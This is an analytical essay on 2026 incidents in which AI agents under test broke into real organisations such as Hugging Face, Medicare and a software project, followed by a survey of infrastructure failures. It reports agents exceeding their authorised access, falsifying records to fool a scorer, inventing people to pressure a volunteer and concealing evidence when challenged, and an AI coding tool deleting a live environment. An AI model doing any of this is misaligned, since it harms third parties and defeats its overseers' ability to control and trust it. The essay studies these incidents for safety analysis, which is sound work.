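Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its own network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and realised that the intruders were probably OpenAI's own agents.

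### Other companies, a code project and a health website

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes that review, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

In four of the six runs, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the made-up company in the exercise. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the site's security software removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into that company's network.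 In the sixth run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments Anthropic was using.

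On 28 July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, caught its own agents taking unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed suspicious traffic leaving the test system and had stopped everything within an hour.

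The break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, did the least damage, but nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. In an internal test, OpenAI had given it a research question about public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency and then broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes an email in which OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

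OpenAI had spotted the breach by 12 August, while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australians on 10 September by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI revealed six other instances of misaligned behaviour in September, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. By the time its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. A notification doesn't necessarily mean a break-in, and the number may still grow, since OpenAI was working through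 about 50 petabytes of records. bzh.life's Ukrainian-language *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* adds that Google's Gemini got into three real companies' systems during a test in May. It describes this as the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic dates its own earliest incidents to April.

### The case for blaming people

The critics see the break-ins as security failures by companies that should have known better. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes this view in its title and points to large gaps in how OpenAI monitored and governed its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

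OpenAI's own timeline supports them. Agents began leaving each other notes in May, and by the end of that month an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and had also seen instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board. They advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents overloaded the service and it broke down. Investigators then discovered that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it, so OpenAI fixed the vulnerability and replaced the service with a fresh copy. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following evening the agents had a new message board.

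The other organisations made more obvious mistakes. Anthropic and Irregular did not check whether the test machines could reach the internet. AISI deliberately left internet access on and had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The Medicare site was an ageing system. Kwon called the hack "not super-sophisticated" and agreed at the hearing that the Australians might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not told them.

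Anthropic favours this explanation for its own case, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It has an obvious interest in saying so, because a faulty connection is easier to fix than a faulty model, but the facts mostly support it. Claude was told to break in somewhere and that everything was simulated, and in most of the runs it treated the real systems as part of the exercise. A human contestant with the same instructions might have made the same mistake, at least for a while.

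Weak security explains how the agents reached outside systems, but not why some of them worked so hard to do it. OpenAI's agents got to the internet through previously unknown flaws, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had accidentally left a connection open. OpenAI's agents then attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. The critics' reading also does little to explain why an agent given a question about health spending ended up running instructions on a government server. Better security would have prevented this, but so would a disposition in the agent to accept a refusal.

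### What were the agents after?

Safety researchers see something closer to what they had predicted, in which many agents work together toward an aim their operators did not intend. AISI says it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University called the Medicare case a possible "significant escalation", according to bzh.life.

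How far the Hugging Face attack supports them depends a good deal on what the agents were trying to achieve. Wijk and colleagues could investigate this because the models write out their reasoning as they work. When the researchers say an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are describing this text and the actions that followed it, which doesn't require assuming that the agent experienced anything.

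Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer, the program that would mark their work, or information about it. Agents could have more than one reason, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 agents and the solutions for about 30, but the researchers did not have time to check the sorting closely. OpenAI says more simply that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online.

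Events on the message board explain the agents' interest in the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret flag for any exercise. But they had also read the ExploitGym research paper, and concluded that the scorer would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. They looked for a way to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer did not in fact read those records, so the agents could have cheated their way to full marks by handing in the flags they had already calculated, without attacking Hugging Face.

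The agents behaved much more like the program that went round in circles collecting points in a racing game than like the machines in the *Terminator* films. OpenAI calls both kinds of behaviour "reward hacking", which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The investigators do not describe any agent that hated people or wanted to rule them. But these agents had the skills to break into a company, while the racing program could do no harm beyond its game.

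In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", presumably after the stories in which a genie grants a wish as worded rather than as meant. Both sides could accept this description. An AI that behaves this way isn't plotting against its users, but it is dangerous to anyone who specifies a task badly, and OpenAI had specified some of its tasks very badly. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

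Critics can fairly say that people set an impossible test and left hundreds of agents with hacking skills alone to work on it for days. AISI's findings suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Some of its prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but in other runs an agent went beyond what it was allowed to do even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

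The agents' motive is evidence against the most frightening version of the safety reading, in which they wanted power or freedom. It is weaker evidence against the argument about instrumental goals, because the paper-clip machine also has a narrow, trivial aim. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 mentioned a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and they were gathering these resources because they looked useful.

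The same argument predicts self-preservation, but the agents showed much less interest in that. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One asked a volunteer to confirm that it accepted "permadeath". Many volunteers had already concluded that they would fail the test whatever they did, which left them little reason to preserve themselves, and the argument doesn't predict self-preservation without a reason. But at least one gave up the very large amount of working time it had left for the sake of the group. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread to unofficial channels.

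### Did they know they were breaking the rules?

The August investigation found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside what OpenAI had authorised, and one gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for carrying on. This contradicts a report by Fortune (2026) at the end of July that OpenAI's models did not know they were hacking and may not even have regarded their work as cheating. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. His observation still stands, since the agents were after information and the investigators know of none that deleted anything at Hugging Face.

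A few agents did hold back. One read about the attack, called it malicious and stayed out. Another found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, although it went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the other agents whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had broken into, and accepted a veto from one that considered this manipulating a real person. This restraint rarely changed what the agents did overall. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records for agents that had thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

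The three Claude models behaved differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and kept attacking it. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The newest model recognised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this sequence somewhat encouraging, but warns against reading much into three isolated incidents.

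There is less evidence that the agents resisted or evaded correction, as a rogue AI would. Agents at OpenAI put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions, and at least 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries. The fakes they found were obvious small tests, and the stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer. The agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. At AISI, by contrast, an agent lied to a real person and hid evidence of what it had done when challenged, though AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

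These findings about what the agents wrote rest mostly on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. The investigators used it because they had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators say they marked the place of any important removals.

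The best evidence that something was wrong with the models themselves comes from OpenAI. When its staff reviewed the research model's training, they found that the process had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating or tampering with its surroundings. Both kinds of behaviour became more common as training went on, which a misconfigured network can't explain. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario". That description is fair for the particular combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and a message board, but it is harder to accept for the behaviour in general after more than 100 notifications.

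### How often, and how hard to stop?

How often agents do this depends heavily on the circumstances. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, 10 of 122 runs were bad, or 8 per cent. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10 and took part in only 43 runs, a rate of 21 per cent. AISI's numbers are small, and most of the activity came from one sustained effort by one agent, but the gap is so wide that a single figure for how likely AI agents are to misbehave would mean very little.

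OpenAI reports that its research models are more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. These results are preliminary and come from the company's own tests. If they hold up, they support Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case for layers of ordinary safeguards. They would also mean that agents are most dangerous while a laboratory is testing them internally with their safeguards off.

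Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on everyone else's defences, which had a mixed record over the summer. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but only after they had spread widely, and a volunteer rejected the malicious code. Neither the two companies that Anthropic reached nor the Australian government had noticed anything. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human.

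In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that current AI systems were not capable of causing a loss of control. A panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the report months before the incidents were discovered that summer, and before anyone had tested some of the models involved, so it can't settle what those incidents mean.

Even so, nothing that happened clearly contradicts it. When Hugging Face cancelled the agents' stolen keys, some agents noted that the keys no longer worked, and one decided to wait. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, and by the 23rd it believed it had shut down every job using that family of models. It found one more copy and shut that down on the 29th. People could switch the agents off once they knew what was happening, but those at OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack had ended.

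Australia's response has focused on human responsibility. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", but he took his complaint to Sam Altman. A government taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will also ask why the government's systems missed the intrusion. The critics are right that people remain answerable for what these agents do. Safety researchers don't deny this, but they worry about agents that are better at such attacks than the ones that spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face for clues about a check that OpenAI wasn't using.

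## How does critical infrastructure fail without any rogue machine?

Ordinary faults have cut off cities' electricity and brought down airlines' computers. As far as anyone knows, the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did neither, though they stole passwords and read files. In August 2003, a stalled computer program and overgrown trees led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in North America. In July 2024, a security company's faulty update crashed millions of computers around the world. Investigators have reconstructed these failures in great detail, so critics who want governments to worry about infrastructure have plenty of evidence of how it breaks.

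### How one failure becomes many

Most equipment failures stay small. A car hits a pole, a street loses power and a crew repairs the line. In a cascading failure, each part that fails adds load to the others or sends them bad data, so they fail too.

Suppose four identical power lines supply a city, and a safety device disconnects any line that carries more than 100 units. In the morning each line carries 70. If one fails, the city still needs 280 units, so the other three carry about 93 each and the system holds. On a hot afternoon people turn on their air conditioning, and each line carries 80. If one fails now, the other three must carry 320 units, or about 107 each. All three disconnect, and the whole city loses power.

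The load rose by only a seventh between the morning and the afternoon. Someone checking only for overloaded lines would have seen nothing wrong at either time, since even 80 is below the limit of 100. Grid operators therefore follow a rule called the N-1 criterion, which requires the system to survive the loss of any one important line or generator. In this example, it allows at most 75 units per line.

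After the morning failure the city still has power, but it is no longer safe, because another failure would leave the last two lines carrying 140 each. To satisfy the N-1 criterion again, the operators must reduce the total on the three lines from 280 to 200, either by rerouting power or by deliberately cutting off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. In the afternoon, shedding 20 of the 320 units in time would have brought the three remaining lines down to 100 each and kept nearly 94 per cent of the supply going.

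More connections help a grid withstand the loss of a line. With ten lines instead of four, each could safely carry 90, because the other nine would share a lost line's load. Real lines share the load unevenly, since more current flows through paths with less resistance. The same connections can also carry a disturbance to places hundreds of miles away.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow began studying accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some accidents result more from a system's design than from anyone's carelessness. He was most worried about systems whose parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. These systems are especially dangerous if they are also tightly coupled, meaning that one part's failure reaches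 others too fast for people to step in. A university is complicated but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture does not shut the library seconds later.

Perrow called accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems "normal" because he thought them unavoidable in the long run, even if rare. Extra safety devices do not always help, since each one is another part that can fail or confuse people. He also argued that people on the spot need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but a tightly coupled system needs everybody to follow a central plan immediately. He doubted that an organisation could do both, and thought society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

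Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do both: air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers, where planes land on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons. These "high-reliability organisations" had remarkably few serious accidents. Their staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes. Carrier crews followed a strict chain of command on ordinary days but deferred to whoever knew most when something went wrong.

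The two theories are hard to test against each other. A long run without accidents may come from skill or luck, and after an accident anyone can say that the organisation was less reliable than it seemed. Aircraft carriers also have enormous budgets and do not have to make a profit, whereas an electricity company has to pay for every spare line. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories in a 1993 study of American nuclear weapons and found enough near-misses to side mostly with Perrow. The dispute matters for policy because Perrow's theory supports making systems simpler and more loosely coupled, while the Berkeley research supports improving training and management.

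### August 2003: the alarms that stopped

Shortly after 2.14 pm on 14 August 2003, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the program got stuck on one alarm while new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had nothing to warn its staff that the alarms had failed, so when the operators saw no alarms, they assumed that all was well.

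At 2.41 pm the main server running the alarms failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The stalled alarm program moved with them, so the backup was exposed to the same fault, and it failed 13 minutes later.

Technicians had restarted the main server by 3.08 pm, and their tests showed that everything was running. But the alarms were still frozen, and the technicians did not ask the operators whether they worked. A neighbouring company had rung at 2.32 pm to say that a line between the two systems had briefly gone out, but FirstEnergy's operator had no matching alarm and dismissed the report. The regional body responsible for monitoring the grid had trouble with its own software and could not foresee the blackout.

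Between 3.05 and 3.42 pm, FirstEnergy lost three major lines, each because it touched a tree that had grown too tall. The lines were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings, so they were not overloaded like the lines in the four-line example. But each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators did not know they had lost the first line, so they could not make the system safe again.

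Operators had almost two hours to notice the problem, and the task force concluded that people could still have prevented the cascade until just before 4.06 pm, when another important line disconnected. After that, it spread too fast for them to stop. Protective devices called relays disconnect a line when they measure a high current and a low voltage, which usually means a short circuit. A severe overload can produce similar readings, so relays disconnected lines that had no fault, which shifted their load onto others. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

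The blackout stopped spreading partly because the disturbances weakened with distance and partly because stronger, more densely connected parts of the grid absorbed them. Once the north-eastern area had separated from the rest of the grid, its disturbances could no longer spread to other regions. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

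The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 more deaths than expected in New York City, a rise of 28 per cent. Likely reasons include people climbing stairs because the lifts had stopped, ambulances taking longer to arrive and pharmacies closing.

The task force said the blackout "could have been prevented", and much of its evidence supports the Berkeley researchers. Better-trained operators would have questioned the alarms' silence, and technicians would have checked their repair with the people who used the alarms. But FirstEnergy cut trees in line with common industry practice, so the blackout can't be blamed simply on one unusually careless company. The task force's main recommendation was to make the industry's reliability rules compulsory, with penalties for breaking them.

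### April 2025: a blackout from too much voltage

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe in which a cascade of power stations disconnected as the voltage rose. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which took almost a year to investigate it. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years.

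Operators have to keep a network's voltage, which is roughly its electrical pressure, within limits. They do this partly by managing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down, while lines that carry less electricity than usual tend to push it up.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes how sensible precautions made things worse. Power flows had begun to swing back and forth that day, and the Spanish and French operators calmed them with agreed steps. But those steps left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. During the swings the voltage had at times been low, so staff had disconnected some of the shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12.32 pm only about 58 per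 cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Staff connected the coils by hand and had no time to connect the rest.

At 12:32:57, Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada. The lost equipment had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Power stations disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high, and each one that disconnected pushed the voltage higher for the others. Spain lost another 727 megawatts 19 seconds later, and 928 more a second after that. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss near Granada, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected as well.

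Spain and Portugal both had automatic load shedding, the remedy that would have saved the city in the four-line example. It operated but could not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers helps when there is too little electricity or too much load on the lines. Here the danger was high voltage, which tends to rise further when load is taken off the lines.

This blackout looks more like one of Perrow's accidents than the 2003 blackout does, because the investigators found no single cause. Spain allowed the voltage to come close to the level at which power stations disconnect. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional power stations did less than they should have to control it. Yet good management would have helped here too, because some plants had protection settings that broke existing requirements, and the investigators say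 engineers already have the technology to fix these problems.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the popular explanation that Spain had too much renewable energy, or too little of the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. This is consistent with the panel's findings, but the way companies controlled wind and solar plants did contribute to the blackout. More automation might have helped, because connecting the shunt reactors by hand was slow.

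More than 50 million people lost power in the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout. Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with a few that can start alone and build small working networks around them. Power Peak Digest reports that eight of these networks were running in Spain by 3.30 pm, although some early attempts had failed. Operators finished restoring Portugal's main grid at 12.22 am and Spain's at 4 am. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) reports that about 99 per cent of Spanish demand was back by 7 am.

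Officials reported eight deaths. Four resulted from fires or carbon monoxide poisoning, which can happen when people use candles, heaters or generators indoors. To look for other victims, Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated how many people would have died without a blackout, allowing for temperature, the season and the pandemic years. In Spain they found 167 more deaths than expected over three days, with a 95 per cent range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for much of the increase. The researchers found no clear excess in Portugal.

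*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had already estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain. The estimate ranged from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so the result could have been chance. The excess was also the twelfth highest among 162 comparable days. Over the whole week, Konstantinoudis and Riou no longer found clear evidence of extra deaths, perhaps because some very frail people had died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The blackout probably killed more than eight people, but it is hard to say how many.

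### July 2024: one update, millions of computers

Power lines fail together because they share a load, while computers can do so because they run the same software, even if they are on different continents and aren't connected.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update that crashed Falcon, its program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature that the company had added in February. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months, because every update that used the feature accepted anything as the 21st item. The July update required something specific, so Falcon tried to read a value that was not there and crashed.

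Falcon works at the core of the operating system, so its crash brought down the whole computer. It also loads early to catch malicious software, so a computer could crash again every time it restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers were caught in this loop. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and health services among those affected. Falcon contains AI models, but CrowdStrike says this kind of update is separate from them.

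CrowdStrike's checks all missed the same mistake. Its tests of the new feature accepted anything as the 21st item, and the program that checked the July file approved it because it wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply all 21. Several earlier updates had also worked on customers' computers without revealing the problem.

CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the file to a small number of computers first and waiting to see what happened. It now releases these updates in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling, because staff have time to stop a bad update before it reaches everyone.

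CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many computers were working again within hours. By the company's own count, about 99 per cent of the usual number were online by 29 July, which is close to normal because the total often varies by about 1 per cent from week to week. That figure doesn't measure what the owners lost during the outage. Hans de Vries of the European Union's cybersecurity agency called the outage "an interesting lesson for the bad guys", SC Media UK reports. An attacker who controlled an update like this could reach the same computers just as quickly.

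### October 2025: Amazon's missing address

A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops everything that depends on it. Organisations usually try to avoid these, but they may unknowingly depend on one through a supplier or a supplier's supplier.

Amazon Web Services rents computing power to other companies. Many of the services in its most popular group of data centres, in Northern Virginia, depend on a database called DynamoDB. InfoQ (2025) explains that in October 2025 a hidden defect affected the automated system that manages DynamoDB's entries in the internet's address book. Other programs could no longer find the database, and customers then had trouble starting new virtual servers and running some kinds of program.

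AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* shows that the knock-on problems lasted much longer than the original one. DynamoDB's errors began at 11.48 pm Pacific time on 19 October and ended less than three hours later. Some of the systems that spread incoming traffic between servers then had connection errors from 5.30 am until after 2 pm. The whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours.

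According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, Amazon's film and music streaming failed and the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Someone sending a message from Europe would have had little reason to think that it depended on a database in Virginia.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a similar, earlier failure in the same region, which also affected services that relied on DynamoDB. Engineers can repair each defect without removing the dependence. Companies could run copies of their services in several regions, but they would have to pay for the copies, and the software that synchronizes them could also fail. There seem to be no reliable estimates of deaths from either the Amazon or the CrowdStrike outage.

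### What if the power stayed off for months?

All four failures were recoverable, and none came close to causing human extinction. The relays that spread the 2003 blackout also protected lines and generators from damage, so engineers had working equipment to restart, and CrowdStrike's customers still had their computers. A failure lasting months would probably require physical damage to equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers, or repeated attacks, with or without AI.

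A long blackout would be a different kind of emergency from a ten-hour one. Hospitals have generators, but generators need fuel, and petrol stations need electricity to pump it. Tall buildings in New York depend on electric pumps for drinking water, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Food spoils without refrigeration, and shops struggle to sell it when payment systems are down. People can get through a day on batteries and stored supplies, so we can't estimate the deaths from a long blackout by multiplying Spain's 167 by the number of days.

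Some of the better evidence on longer failures comes from Florida, where Hurricane Irma cut power to some nursing homes but not others. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that residents of homes that lost power were about 25 per cent more likely to die within a week of the storm, and about 10 per cent more likely within 30 days. Comparing homes in the same state during the same hurricane helps to separate the effect of losing power from the effect of the storm. But nursing home residents are much frailer than most people, and results elsewhere vary. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on deaths in the Tokyo area.

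Puerto Rico is the closest modern example of a power failure lasting months. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, some households waited most of a year for electricity, and researchers estimated thousands of excess deaths on an island of more than three million people. The hurricane itself caused some of those deaths. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and repair crews from places that still had electricity, and such help would be much harder to arrange if a whole continent lost power.

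Nobody has observed a large, rich country without electricity for months, so the most frightening estimates rest on very little evidence. At a congressional hearing in 2008, a member asked about a forthcoming novel in which a nuclear explosion high above the United States destroys its infrastructure and most of the population dies within a year. The chairman of an official commission on the threat replied that this death toll was in the right range, which may be true but was not based on measurement.

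Extinction would require much more than a long blackout in one country. North America has three largely separate grids, and the 2003 blackout hit an area with about a tenth of the load on one of them. Faulty software can cross such boundaries, but the CrowdStrike update affected only computers running the company's Falcon software. If electricity failed everywhere at once and stayed off, hunger and disease could kill an enormous number of people. But hundreds of millions of people already live without mains electricity, and many of them grow their own food.

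## What does AI add to the fragility of infrastructure?

AI played no important part in any of those blackouts and outages, but it could make future ones more likely. Companies could let it control equipment directly, or let it write and change the software that services run on. Its data centres use so much electricity that they can disturb the grid, and attackers can use AI to break into computer systems. The evidence for these dangers ranges from a consultancy's prediction to events that engineers have measured.

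### Letting AI run the equipment

In a virtual power plant, software controls a large number of home batteries, car chargers and thermostats together so that they can do some of the work of a power station. Suppose a company controls 200,000 home batteries that can each supply or absorb 5 kilowatts. Together they can supply 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor. If the software sets them all to charge when they should be supplying power, the grid loses 1,000 megawatts of supply and gains 1,000 megawatts of demand. That 2,000-megawatt swing is about as much generation as Spain lost in the 20 seconds before its grid collapsed in April 2025. Operators keep reserves for sudden losses, so the mistake wouldn't necessarily cause a blackout. But 200,000 households acting separately would be very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

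Jennifer Sensiba thinks the debate about AI safety should focus on accidents like this. In a June 2026 CleanTechnica article, *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn’t Happening*, she dismisses "John Connor fantasies", named after a hero of the *Terminator* films. She complains that AI laboratories put nearly all their effort into preventing mistakes and very little into preparing for when prevention fails, which she likens to building a flood wall without an evacuation plan. An error that spread through a virtual power plant could also cut off water pumps, phone masts and car chargers, and operators might have only minutes to act. She wants laboratories, utilities and emergency services to agree in advance on who gives the orders, and to practise until the response is almost a reflex.

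This is sensible advice whatever causes the failure, but Sensiba has no example of AI causing one. Her examples are the 2003 blackout, the 2021 Texas freeze and the Colonial Pipeline attack of the same year, in which hackers got into a billing system and fuel stopped flowing to the American East Coast. These are good evidence that failures spread from one kind of infrastructure to another, but they don't show how much AI raises the risk of such failures.

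Gartner, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject, goes much further. *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts that this will happen by 2028. Gartner's example is a model that mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off whole regions to protect the grid. That could happen, but the announcement gives no probability or method, so the forecast is best treated as a guess. It also doesn't define a shutdown, so people could argue about whether an hour without one payment network would count.

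Gartner recommends a kill switch that only authorised operators can use. This helps only if someone knows when to press it and has time to do so. FirstEnergy's operators did not realise in 2003 that anything was wrong, and Spain's had only seconds in 2025. Gartner's other suggestions would help earlier, because it wants companies to test every change on a detailed simulation of the real system and to be able to reverse the change quickly.

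Government agencies have been more cautious about giving AI control. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and valves. The agencies advised against letting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make safety decisions in these systems. They wanted people to stay in charge, with a safe way to keep operating if the AI failed. They also preferred sending data out to an AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in.

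An AI system that can only advise operators could not open a valve itself. It would still carry some risk, because it could give bad advice, and operators who have received good advice for a year may stop checking it.

### Letting AI write the software

Amazon has already had an outage involving an AI coding tool, though the company and the press disagree about the cause. Hong Kong's The Standard relays a Financial Times report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own tool, change a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the setup in which the system runs), and the outage lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times also reported that Amazon's AI tools had contributed to at least one other outage that month.

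Amazon blames user error. It says someone had given the tool more access than it should have had, which could happen with any tool or with an engineer working by hand. It also says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, the service customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon calls the claim about a second outage "entirely false".

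Amazon's and the newspaper's explanations of the December interruption can both be true. Somebody gave Kiro too much access, and Kiro used it to do something drastic. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had the same permissions as human operators, and that nobody had to approve their changes. Amazon made peer review compulsory for access to live systems only after the interruption. Amazon is right that an engineer could have made the same mistake, but widespread use of such tools creates many more opportunities to make it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, managers had set a target of 80 per cent weekly use for Kiro.

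In March 2026, Amazon held a compulsory meeting about several recent outages. Rogelberg (2026), writing for Fortune, cites a Financial Times report that AI coding features had contributed to some of them. But none of the reported AI-related failures was nearly as serious as Amazon's October 2025 outage, which the company blamed on a bug in conventional automation.

### The outages of November 2026

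In one week of November 2026, Microsoft's email failed for millions of people, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country, and Chase customers had trouble accessing their money. Apple's payment service and a classified network at the US National Security Agency also went down. Many people suspected a cyberattack, but officials said they had no sign of one, or of any link between the outages.

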